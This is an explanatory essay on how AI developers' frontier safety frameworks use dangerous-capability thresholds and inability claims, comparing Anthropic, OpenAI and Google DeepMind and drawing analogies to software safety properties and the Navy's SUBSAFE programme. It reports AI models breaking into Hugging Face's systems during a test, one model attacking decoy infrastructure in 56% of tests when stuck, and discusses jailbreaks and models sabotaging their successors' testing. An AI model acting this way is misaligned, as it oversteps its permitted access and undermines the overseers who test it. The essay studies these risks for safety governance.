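# Capability thresholds as specifications of what an AI model must not be able to do

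## What are dangerous-capability thresholds and how do developers use them?

A dangerous-capability threshold is a written description of something harmful that an AI model might become able to do. The model's developer sets the threshold in advance and promises stronger protections for any model that reaches it. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives someone with only basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. Under the framework, OpenAI must put strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model. The framework also sets a higher "Critical" threshold for these weapons.

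Documents like this one are generally called frontier safety frameworks. They are published policies on severe risks from a developer's most capable models. OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sixteen companies promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, and nine of those used capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The policies began as voluntary, but lawmakers have started to build on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define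 measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

### The if-then rule

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes the principle behind its policy as "conditional, or if-then, commitments", meaning that if a model has a certain ability, the company must protect it in a certain way.

The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how a disaster could come about with a model's help, covering who would want it, what they would have to do, and where they would get stuck today. The developer then identifies the ability that would get them unstuck and makes that the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the most explicit on this point, traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them.

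Developers then run tests, called evaluations, on a new model before release, and some repeat them during training and afterwards. If the results put the model below the threshold, the company may go ahead without the extra safeguards. If the model has reached the threshold, the company must delay release until the safeguards are ready. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include a condition like this for halting deployment, and eight include one for halting development.

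However, tests do not always show clearly whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic reports that when some of its models came close to one and its staff remained unsure whether they had passed it, the company applied the safeguards anyway. Google tries to leave itself a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before the real one. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made no final determination but had already paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

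In practice, the "then" half of the rule applies once the model has the ability or the developer can no longer rule it out. A company that wants to release a model without the extra safeguards therefore needs grounds for saying that the ability is absent. A lack of evidence that it is present is not enough.

### The three main frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) wrote the first frameworks, and other companies' policies broadly resemble them.

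| Developer | First version | Latest version, December 2026 | Domains covered | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Two for weapons, one each for sabotage and research |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
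| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Tracked (in some domains) and Critical |

Anthropic was the first developer to adopt a policy based on capability thresholds. Its original policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required the next level of protection for any model that passed a threshold. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic would pause if it could not provide that protection in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

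The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in February, weakened the link between the thresholds and the company's commitments. It has a table with two sets of responses to the thresholds: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company's own plans list protections it already has: classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), controls on who gets exemptions from them, and security against theft. For a model that could help make novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry have protection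 that would hold up against well-resourced attackers. It estimates that this would take security at roughly the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND, one below the level aimed at the most capable state hackers.

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The rewrite reduced the framework to two levels, High and Critical, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents as thresholds that map to specific operational commitments. A model at the High level needs security controls during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model at the Critical level is dangerous even before release, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that it had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be,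 and it was to halt further development until it had.

That text is still the latest public version, though OpenAI says it will replace it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August 2026 the company thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's tighter safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to declare Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). By November, it was describing new safety reviews for each stage from training to release (OpenAI, *Managing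 frontier AI risk*, 2026). The rewritten framework does not appear to have been published by December 2026. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's legal duties, and the Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 17 May 2024 and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's archive entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. Version 3.1 then added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner. A model that reaches a Critical level for misuse needs protection against theft and,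 before external release, measures that bring the remaining risk down to what Google considers acceptable. In making that judgement, Google may count the added risk as low if other companies' public models can already do the same and have few protections. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes through the levels domain by domain for its newest model.

The domains differ in where the danger comes from. With weapons and cyberattacks, the usual worry is that a person will misuse the model. Automated AI research is worrying because of its speed. If models do the work of research teams, every other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it. In the last domain, loss of control, the danger comes from the model itself, which might, for example, sabotage the testing of its successors. The frameworks differ most on this domain. Anthropic has a threshold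 for it, and Google has a Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as being in a test). OpenAI lists long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as research topics. These topics have no thresholds of their own, but they add requirements for a model that has reached a threshold elsewhere.

### Why capabilities became the trigger

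Developers could have tied their promises to training computation or estimated risk instead of capabilities. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, compares these options. Training computation is easy to count, but better algorithms can produce a model with a dangerous ability using little of it. An estimate of risk, such as expected deaths per year, would be closest to what people care about, but AI lacks the long record of failures that lets aviation regulators work with such figures. Capabilities are a compromise because they indicate danger better than computation does and are easier to measure than risk.

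Capability thresholds also let a company act early, because it can test what a model is able to do before anyone outside has used it, while it can still withhold the model. OpenAI sets thresholds for an area only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that evaluations can closely track the potential for severe harm. The others are that the path to harm is plausible, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's list of thresholds therefore partly reflects what testers know how to measure. For instance, OpenAI lists help with nuclear and radiological weapons as a research area, while Google has a threshold for it.

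The most fundamental reason for using capability thresholds is that an inability protects against many sources of harm at once. A model that cannot design a pathogen cannot do so by accident, or deliberately if its training has gone wrong. It also cannot do so for a criminal who has talked it out of its refusals or stolen a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer therefore does not have to predict what users will want or how the model is inclined to behave. Even for sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic expects early arguments for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

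A model needs a dangerous capability to cause harm through it, but it may have the capability and never cause harm. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, accordingly describes capability levels as a proxy for risk, with companies presuming that a model past a certain level is too dangerous without protective measures. This presumption is cautious, but it requires nothing extra of a company until a model reaches the threshold, which probably helped the idea spread. Anthropic hoped that its policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to adopt similar policies, and it believes that both happened. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would create wider agreement about the risks, but this mostly did not happen because the results were too ambiguous to persuade outsiders.

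### The terms, on one example

Suppose a company wants to release a model and has a threshold for breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance.

The model's *capability* is what someone can get it to do with serious effort, which here means whether it can break into the network. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do in given circumstances. Of two models equally able to break in, one might do so only when a user asks, while the other might try the locked server on its own because an ordinary programming job has stalled for lack of a password.

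*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance. A model may fail at a task when testers type in a single request, but succeed when they give it hacking tools, a way to keep notes and a hundred attempts. How hard testers try matters because others will try too. Google acknowledges that outside actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting a capability than the company put into its assessment.

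*Safeguards* are measures meant to keep a capable model from causing harm. Examples include a classifier that blocks requests to attack a network and a rule that gives only approved security researchers access to the full model. Refusals are also safeguards, because declining to attack a network doesn't remove the model's ability to do it, and someone who finds the right wording may still get the attack.

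An *inability claim* is a claim that the model cannot do a given task, whoever uses it and however they try, within stated limits. In the example, the company would claim that the model cannot break into a well-defended network, even for a skilled user with good tools and a stated budget of computing time. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the model could break in, the company might argue that only vetted customers can use that ability, that monitoring would catch abuse within minutes, and that thieves could not steal the weights, and support each point with test results. Google requires a safety case for models that reach a Critical level.

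For a model below the threshold, the argument is much shorter. A certain kind of catastrophe requires an ability that the model lacks, so the model cannot contribute much to that catastrophe. If the developer is wrong about the model's abilities, the argument fails, because it relies on no other protection. Google accepts a model that has reached none of its capability levels because "it should not possess the capabilities required". OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, until then, its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, even without safeguards.

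The inability claim thus serves as a specification, a statement of what a system must or must not do that is precise enough to check the system against. It is an unusual specification because the company states only what the model must be unable to do, not how it should behave.

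## What does "the model must not be able to do X" assert?

"This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon" sounds like a statement about the model alone. But whether people succeed with a model also depends on who they are, what they can spend and how they go about it. Written out in full, an inability claim has this form:

*For model M and task X, whoever the user is within a class U, and whichever method they choose among those their skill, money and time allow, their chance of achieving X is below p.*

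Many thresholds concern uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success when they have the model's help. A determined novice might have some small chance of making a weapon from textbooks, and the model isn't responsible for that part. What has to stay small is then a difference:

Pr(success with M) − Pr(success with baseline tools only) < d

A claim about uplift therefore needs a baseline as well, and a limit d on the increase.

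### Which details the developers fill in

The table below sets out four thresholds from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's current policy.

| | OpenAI High: known biological or chemical weapons | Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI Critical: cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | A team with support from recent PhDs of top programmes | None beyond someone to set a goal |
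| Money and time | No figure | No figure | Millions of dollars; no time limit | No figure |
| Baseline | Tools of 2021 | None | The best AI models of 2023 | None |
| Size of effect | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly help" | Replaces scarce world-leading specialists | Works on "many" hardened systems |

Both companies are fairly specific about the user and vague about almost everything else. Neither gives a value for p or d, so a reader can't tell whether "meaningful" assistance means that one novice in ten succeeds or one in ten thousand. Nor do they say how long the novice has, although a model that gets someone to a weapon in a month poses a different danger from one that gets them there after five years of full-time work.

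The thresholds for automated AI research are more exact. One of OpenAI's two definitions of its Critical level requires a model to bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and requires that pace to last for several months. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI progress has sped up dramatically. Companies can be more exact here because they are themselves the relevant users. Google, for example, does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. Companies can't do the same for weapons, because the relevant users are people they don't know.

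The developers promise to try seriously to draw out what a model can do. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the strongest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best harness (the software that gives a model tools and repeated attempts) available at the time. It mentions further training as something to test when it plans to release the weights. Google tries to match the systems that people are likely to build with the model. These policies are reasonable, but the claim that a model cannot do X covers every method, not just the good ones available today.

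### Why "every" matters

If a company claims without qualification that its model cannot do X, one success refutes the claim, but no number of failures proves it, because the next person may try something that none of the testers thought of. Repeated failures give some evidence about the methods the testers used (how much is a question of statistics), but very little about other methods.

Allowing a small probability p complicates this slightly. A single success no longer proves that the chance is above p, since it might have been luck. However, a user can often try again. If each attempt works with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

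1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. The limit p therefore has to apply to everything a user could try within their budget. A rate per attempt can be badly misleading, depending on the task. Someone attacking a computer network can often retry with little effort and knows at once when they are in, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is able to do the task in practice. The same success rate is perhaps not enough for growing a pathogen, where the user may lose weeks and materials on each failure and may not realise that it was a failure.

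OpenAI's tests of Astra, its first Critical model for cybersecurity, show how a claim that a model cannot do something can be refuted. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that started from a single web page and ended with commands running on the computer itself. The attack showed that Astra could break that browser, but the threshold mentions "many" hardened systems. OpenAI also relied on a second attack, on an operating system, and on benchmark results to reach its conclusion, so it needed judgement even though it had working attacks.

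To show that a model can do X, the success also has to be at X itself. When X is a weapon, testers usually can't try it, so they test a safer substitute, and success at that is weaker evidence. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but passing them does not necessarily mean that it has.

"Every method" includes methods that nobody has invented yet. A released set of weights doesn't change, but people keep finding better ways to use it, which is why OpenAI treats any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may achieve. Taken literally, an inability claim is therefore partly a forecast. A developer could make the claim more modest by dating it, for instance by saying that nobody with a million dollars could achieve X using the methods known this year. A dated claim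 is much easier to support, but it goes out of date as methods improve. OpenAI partly does this when it approves a model under the Frontier Governance Framework, by recording the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might stop holding.

### Cannot, does not, is prevented

The words "must not" and "cannot" are also ambiguous in another way, including in the frameworks themselves. OpenAI's list of claims a company might make about a dangerous model with safeguards includes "Malicious users cannot use the model to cause the severe harm", on the grounds that the model refuses harmful requests and its refusals hold up against jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around them). Another claim on the list is that the model "can't take actions that cause harm" because it lacks the necessary permissions. In both cases the model may still be capable of the harmful task. The same words can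 therefore express at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

**The model cannot do X.** In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research. To support such a claim, testers have to do all they can to help the model succeed and find that it still fails, without counting refusals as failures.

**The model does not do X.** This is a claim about propensity. After its models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and placed decoy targets around them to see whether a model that got stuck would attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. Evidence for this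 kind of claim comes from observing a model that has both the ability and the opportunity to do X, in situations similar to those it will meet in use. The results may not hold in other situations, and OpenAI cautions that its figures describe behaviour under the test conditions.

**Something prevents the model from doing X, or prevents users from getting X out of it.** Supporting this claim requires a record of how often people succeed when they try hard to get past the protections. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate would be alarming if refusals were the only protection, but OpenAI adds classifiers to detect abuse, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and limits on who may use the most advanced functions. The claim therefore depends on all the layers together. Constantin puts the computing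 overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Refusals are a borderline case, because they count as safeguards but come from the model's own trained dispositions, like any other propensity.

A model that cannot do X also does not do X, and nothing needs to prevent it. But a model that does not do X, or is prevented from doing it, may still be able to. This makes inability the most valuable of the three claims. A thief who copies Astra's weights, for instance, gets its abilities without OpenAI's classifiers or access rules. Evidence for one claim is also easy to mistake for evidence for another. If a model never attacks a decoy, its testers have learned something about its propensity, but not whether it could have succeeded.

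For sabotage by the model itself, developers already combine evidence about the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the safeguards around it. Anthropic expects that, as this risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument for safety will combine access restrictions, monitoring, tests showing that the model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. OpenAI lists a model's inability to act autonomously under "safeguards", alongside alignment and oversight.

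### A trigger rather than a requirement

A threshold is only the "if" part of the if-then rule, which is logically equivalent to requiring that the model be either unable to do X or adequately safeguarded. Strictly speaking, then, developers don't require that the model be unable to do X, although the discussion so far has treated this as a requirement.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 took almost this form. Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above the thresholds and the company had put the next level of safeguards in place. OpenAI writes in the 2025 change log to its framework that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". None of the three companies promises to keep its models from gaining dangerous abilities. They have an obvious reason not to, since the skill that lets Astra attack a browser also lets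 it find flaws that the browser's makers need to fix.

There are four combinations:

| | Without the extra safeguards | With adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Unable** | Permitted. The case for safety rests on the inability claim alone. | Permitted. The safeguards are a precaution. |
| **Able** | Forbidden in principle, with exceptions. | Permitted. The case for safety rests on the safeguards. |

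*Unable, without the extra safeguards.* This was the normal situation for frontier models until about 2025.

*Unable, with safeguards.* A company may apply safeguards to a model that can't do X because it isn't sure whether the model can. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. If such a model later turns out to be able to do X, the safeguards are already in place.

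A capability threshold does not cap a model's ability, since a model that crosses it can still be deployed with safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, describes Astra, which has a Critical rating, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

*Able, without safeguards.* This is the combination the frameworks exist to exclude, but each company leaves some room:

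- Google requires its measures against misuse only for external deployment, so a model past a misuse threshold may remain in internal use without them, although the rules on securing its weights still apply. Google may also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.
- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must then say so publicly, judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor.
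- Anthropic commits to delaying development only in limited circumstances. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model of its own that can automate AI research, and even then only while it believes it has a significant lead. It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

For its lower-tier threshold on AI research and misalignment, Google may also accept a model that it considers very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Such a model could be acceptable even if it is able to do X and no safeguard prevents it from doing so.

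Thresholds are therefore specifications only in a qualified sense. "The model must not be able to do X" is short for "the model must not be able to do X unless it has adequate safeguards", so what is required of a model that can do X depends entirely on what counts as "adequate". The unqualified version applies only to models that a company releases without the extra safeguards. Errors are hard to notice for these models, because the company releases a model it has wrongly judged unable to do X under the same conditions as one that really is unable. A company that makes this error believes it is in the top left of the table when it is in the bottom left, and it may find out only when somebody succeeds at X.

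### Negative requirements in computing

Engineers often specify what must never happen, and some of these requirements work very well. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport named them *safety properties* and distinguished them from *liveness properties*. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. If two programs share a printer, a safety property is that they never print at the same time, and a liveness property is that a program waiting for the printer eventually gets it.

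*Defining Liveness* (Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, 1985) made the idea exact. It treats a run of a program as the sequence of states the program passes through. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which nothing can repair the violation. For example, once two programs have printed over each other, nothing they do later can undo it.

Safety properties are therefore like inability claims in that one bad run refutes them, but no number of good runs proves them. Programmers do still prove them, by reasoning about the program instead of just running it. They look for an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and rules out the bad state. For the printer, the invariant might be that only one program at a time holds a certain token, and that a program prints only while holding it. The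 program may have infinitely many runs, but it has a finite number of instructions, so checking that each one preserves the invariant covers every run.

Inability claims are so hard to prove because they cover all the programs that people could build from a model by giving it tools, training it further or running many copies together. A safety property is also a negative claim, but it covers only the runs of one fixed program. A proof about one of the programs built from a model would not carry over to the others. Even for a single program, nobody knows how to write the invariant, because the individual steps of a language model are multiplications and additions, and there is no known way to specify which patterns of them amount to designing a pathogen. The bad event may also happen outside the computer, in a laboratory, with the model's answers as only one of its causes.

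Claims about prevention can be much closer to Lamport's safety properties. For example, "No account without approval can reach the unrestricted model" is a safety property of fairly ordinary software, and engineers could in principle prove it.

### SUBSAFE and objective quality evidence

The US Navy faced a more physical negative requirement after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in October 2003 that *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, workers had checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14% below standard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 may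 have been defective.

The Navy could extrapolate from 145 joints because it knew what the other joints were and roughly how many there were. Testers who have tried 145 ways of getting a model to do X can't extrapolate like this, because they have neither a list nor a rough count of the ways they haven't tried.

The Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme within the year. "The submarine must not flood and sink" can't be tested directly, since a submarine that has returned from every dive so far may still fail on the next one. So the Navy identified the structures, systems and components that keep water out or let the crew recover if water gets in. It set requirements for the design, material, fabrication and testing of these parts, and it certifies a submarine only if there is *objective quality evidence* that the parts meet the requirements. Sullivan gave the Navy's definition of this evidence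 as any statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, in numbers or in words, that rests on observations, measurements or tests which others can verify. An ultrasound record of a particular joint would count, but an experienced engineer's confidence in the joint would not.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, devotes a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to SUBSAFE as an example of a successful safety programme. She attributes its success partly to its narrow scope, since it covers flooding and recovery from flooding and leaves other hazards to other programmes. She also stresses the separation of powers between the managers responsible for cost and schedule, the engineers who set the technical standards and the staff who check compliance. She notes that the programme does not use probabilistic risk assessment, because such estimates usually can't be verified.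 The Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has lost one since, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training presumably contributed to the improvement.

The comparison partly holds. Both requirements are negative, both concern disasters too serious to learn about by trial and error, and in both cases a good record so far proves little. But AI developers, by their own account, often don't meet the Navy's standard of evidence. Google says that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" in deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

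But the developers can't simply copy the Navy's method, because it depends on knowing how a submarine floods. Water has to come in through the hull or through something that penetrates it, and the drawings show every such place. If all of those parts are sound, water has no way in. Developers have no drawing that links a model's weights to its abilities, so they can't list the parts that would have to be defective or absent for the model to be unable to design a pathogen, and then inspect them. The pressure at a given depth also doesn't change, while the methods people use with a model improve. And the Navy controls any later work on a certified part and requires fresh evidence before the submarine dives again, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can modify them without the developer's permission.

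The method transfers better to the safeguards than to the model. A company built its own classifiers, account checks and the servers that store the weights, so it knows what each is supposed to do. It can write requirements for these parts and collect verifiable evidence on each, much as the Navy does for a valve. The company still has to test the model as a whole.

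## How precisely do the frameworks define X?

Before a company's staff can test a model against a threshold, they have to agree on what counts as reaching it, and the published wording only partly defines that. The table below compares the three companies' main thresholds, with the words most likely to decide a close case in quotation marks. Google's wording dates from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
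|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: gives novices "meaningful" help in making known weapons | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | Gives enough help with "high impact" attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
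| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at "competitive costs", or AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration" | High: is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant" mid-career engineer | Has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating", or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) sets no threshold for cyberattacks. It lists the ability to carry them out as one to investigate, because Anthropic could not yet tell where to set a threshold or which protections a model past it would need. Another reason was that defenders might benefit from the same skills.

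### Where competent assessors could disagree

Anthropic hasn't specified which comparison determines whether a model can "significantly help" with making a weapon. Suppose that 5% of science graduates complete a safe stand-in for one stage of weapon-making with only a search engine, and 9% complete it with a model's help. One assessor could conclude that the model significantly helps because it almost doubled the success rate, while another could conclude that it doesn't because 91% still failed.

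The result of a trial can also depend on who takes part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as its example of a basic technical background. That covers both a programmer with no laboratory experience and a microbiology graduate who spent a summer growing cell cultures. If a model enables the microbiologist but not the programmer to make a weapon, assessors could reasonably disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. OpenAI's wording, a basic *relevant* technical background, suggests someone more like the microbiologist.

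Anthropic used to define this threshold more precisely. In March 2025 it compared what attackers could do with full access to the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start, which suggests that it meant the programmer. Anthropic acknowledged in its notes that the comparison was hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It also kept a confidential list of abilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections. Anthropic removed the one-year limit and the 2023 baseline from this threshold in its February 2026 rewrite.

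One word can change which models a threshold covers. The main text of the March 2025 policy describes a model that helps people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, but the detailed definition in the appendix says "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet the appendix definition but not the one in the main text. The current policy uses "and".

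"Serious potential for catastrophic damages" is even harder to apply. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. If a model helped a novice make enough nerve agent to kill 300 people in an underground station, those deaths would fall well short of the examples. But a novice who can make one batch can perhaps make twenty, and an assessor could argue that "potential" covers the harm all twenty could do.

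Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous because "severe scale" could describe either the attack or the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model adds one in ten thousand to the probability of an attack that would kill a million people. The additional expected harm is 100 deaths. The model has reached the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but 100 deaths may be too few if it describes the expected harm.

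In cybersecurity, Astra's Critical rating rested partly on its attack on a browser, but whether a browser is a "critical system" depends on which systems the assessor has in mind. Hospitals and banks run browsers on most of their computers, but an assessor thinking of power stations would want to see an attack on industrial controls. A model might also reliably break into three browsers and two phone operating systems but fail against every industrial controller. Five products may not be "many", but they run on billions of devices.

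The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers but still leave room for dispute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If OpenAI saw the same increase, an assessor who counted code would probably conclude that every researcher had gained the equivalent of an engineer, and that OpenAI had reached its High threshold. An assessor who measured how much sooner research projects finished might find a much smaller effect, since more code doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for an experiment to run. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on how long a "generational" improvement takes, and the company decides what to call a generation.

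In practice, someone inside the company settles these questions. Anthropic gives the job to its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Anthropic accepts that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide whether developers' arguments are adequate.

### How Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed

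Anthropic has tried harder than most to put a number on one of its thresholds, and it has revised the result repeatedly. In March 2025 it had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. As a shortcut, Anthropic treated a model as below both thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

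To define "dramatic acceleration", Anthropic used effective training compute, a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Progress would reach the threshold if, within one year, the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. A projection of such growth would also count. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used in training had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms were worth another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training were worth a factor of 3:

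4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Growth compounds, so two years at this rate multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or about 1,200. Anthropic rounded this to roughly 1,000.

The figure is less exact than it looks, because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have put the threshold at about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200-fold. The detailed definition also had no separate test of what caused the growth, so on a literal reading, a burst of data-centre construction could have met it with no help from AI.

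Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced all this with one sentence. A model would reach the threshold if Anthropic determined that it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new version kept the baseline period but dropped the arithmetic and the lower threshold about entry-level researchers.

Readers soon noticed that the sentence had two meanings. As Anthropic explained in April, it could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling the productivity of researchers. The company had meant the rate of improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made this explicit. It also added the other route to the threshold, the ability to replace Anthropic's whole research staff, and set two conditions for dramatic acceleration:

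- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, so that if the trend continued, progress could accelerate further.

The April policy gives an example in which, in a normal year, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. This is much smaller than the earlier 1,000, mostly because the example leaves out improvements made after training. Without them, the 2025 estimate would have given (4.2 × 2.8)² ≈ 138.

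The same example shows why productivity and progress differ. Suppose AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. Computing power still grows only threefold, because AI researchers can't build chip factories any faster. Effective compute then grows 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which normally takes a year and a half (9-fold in the first year and 3-fold in the next six months). The company would be only halfway between normal progress and the threshold. To reach 81-fold with the same computing power, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Doubling the researchers' productivity may not even double algorithmic progress, because they also need computing power for their experiments.

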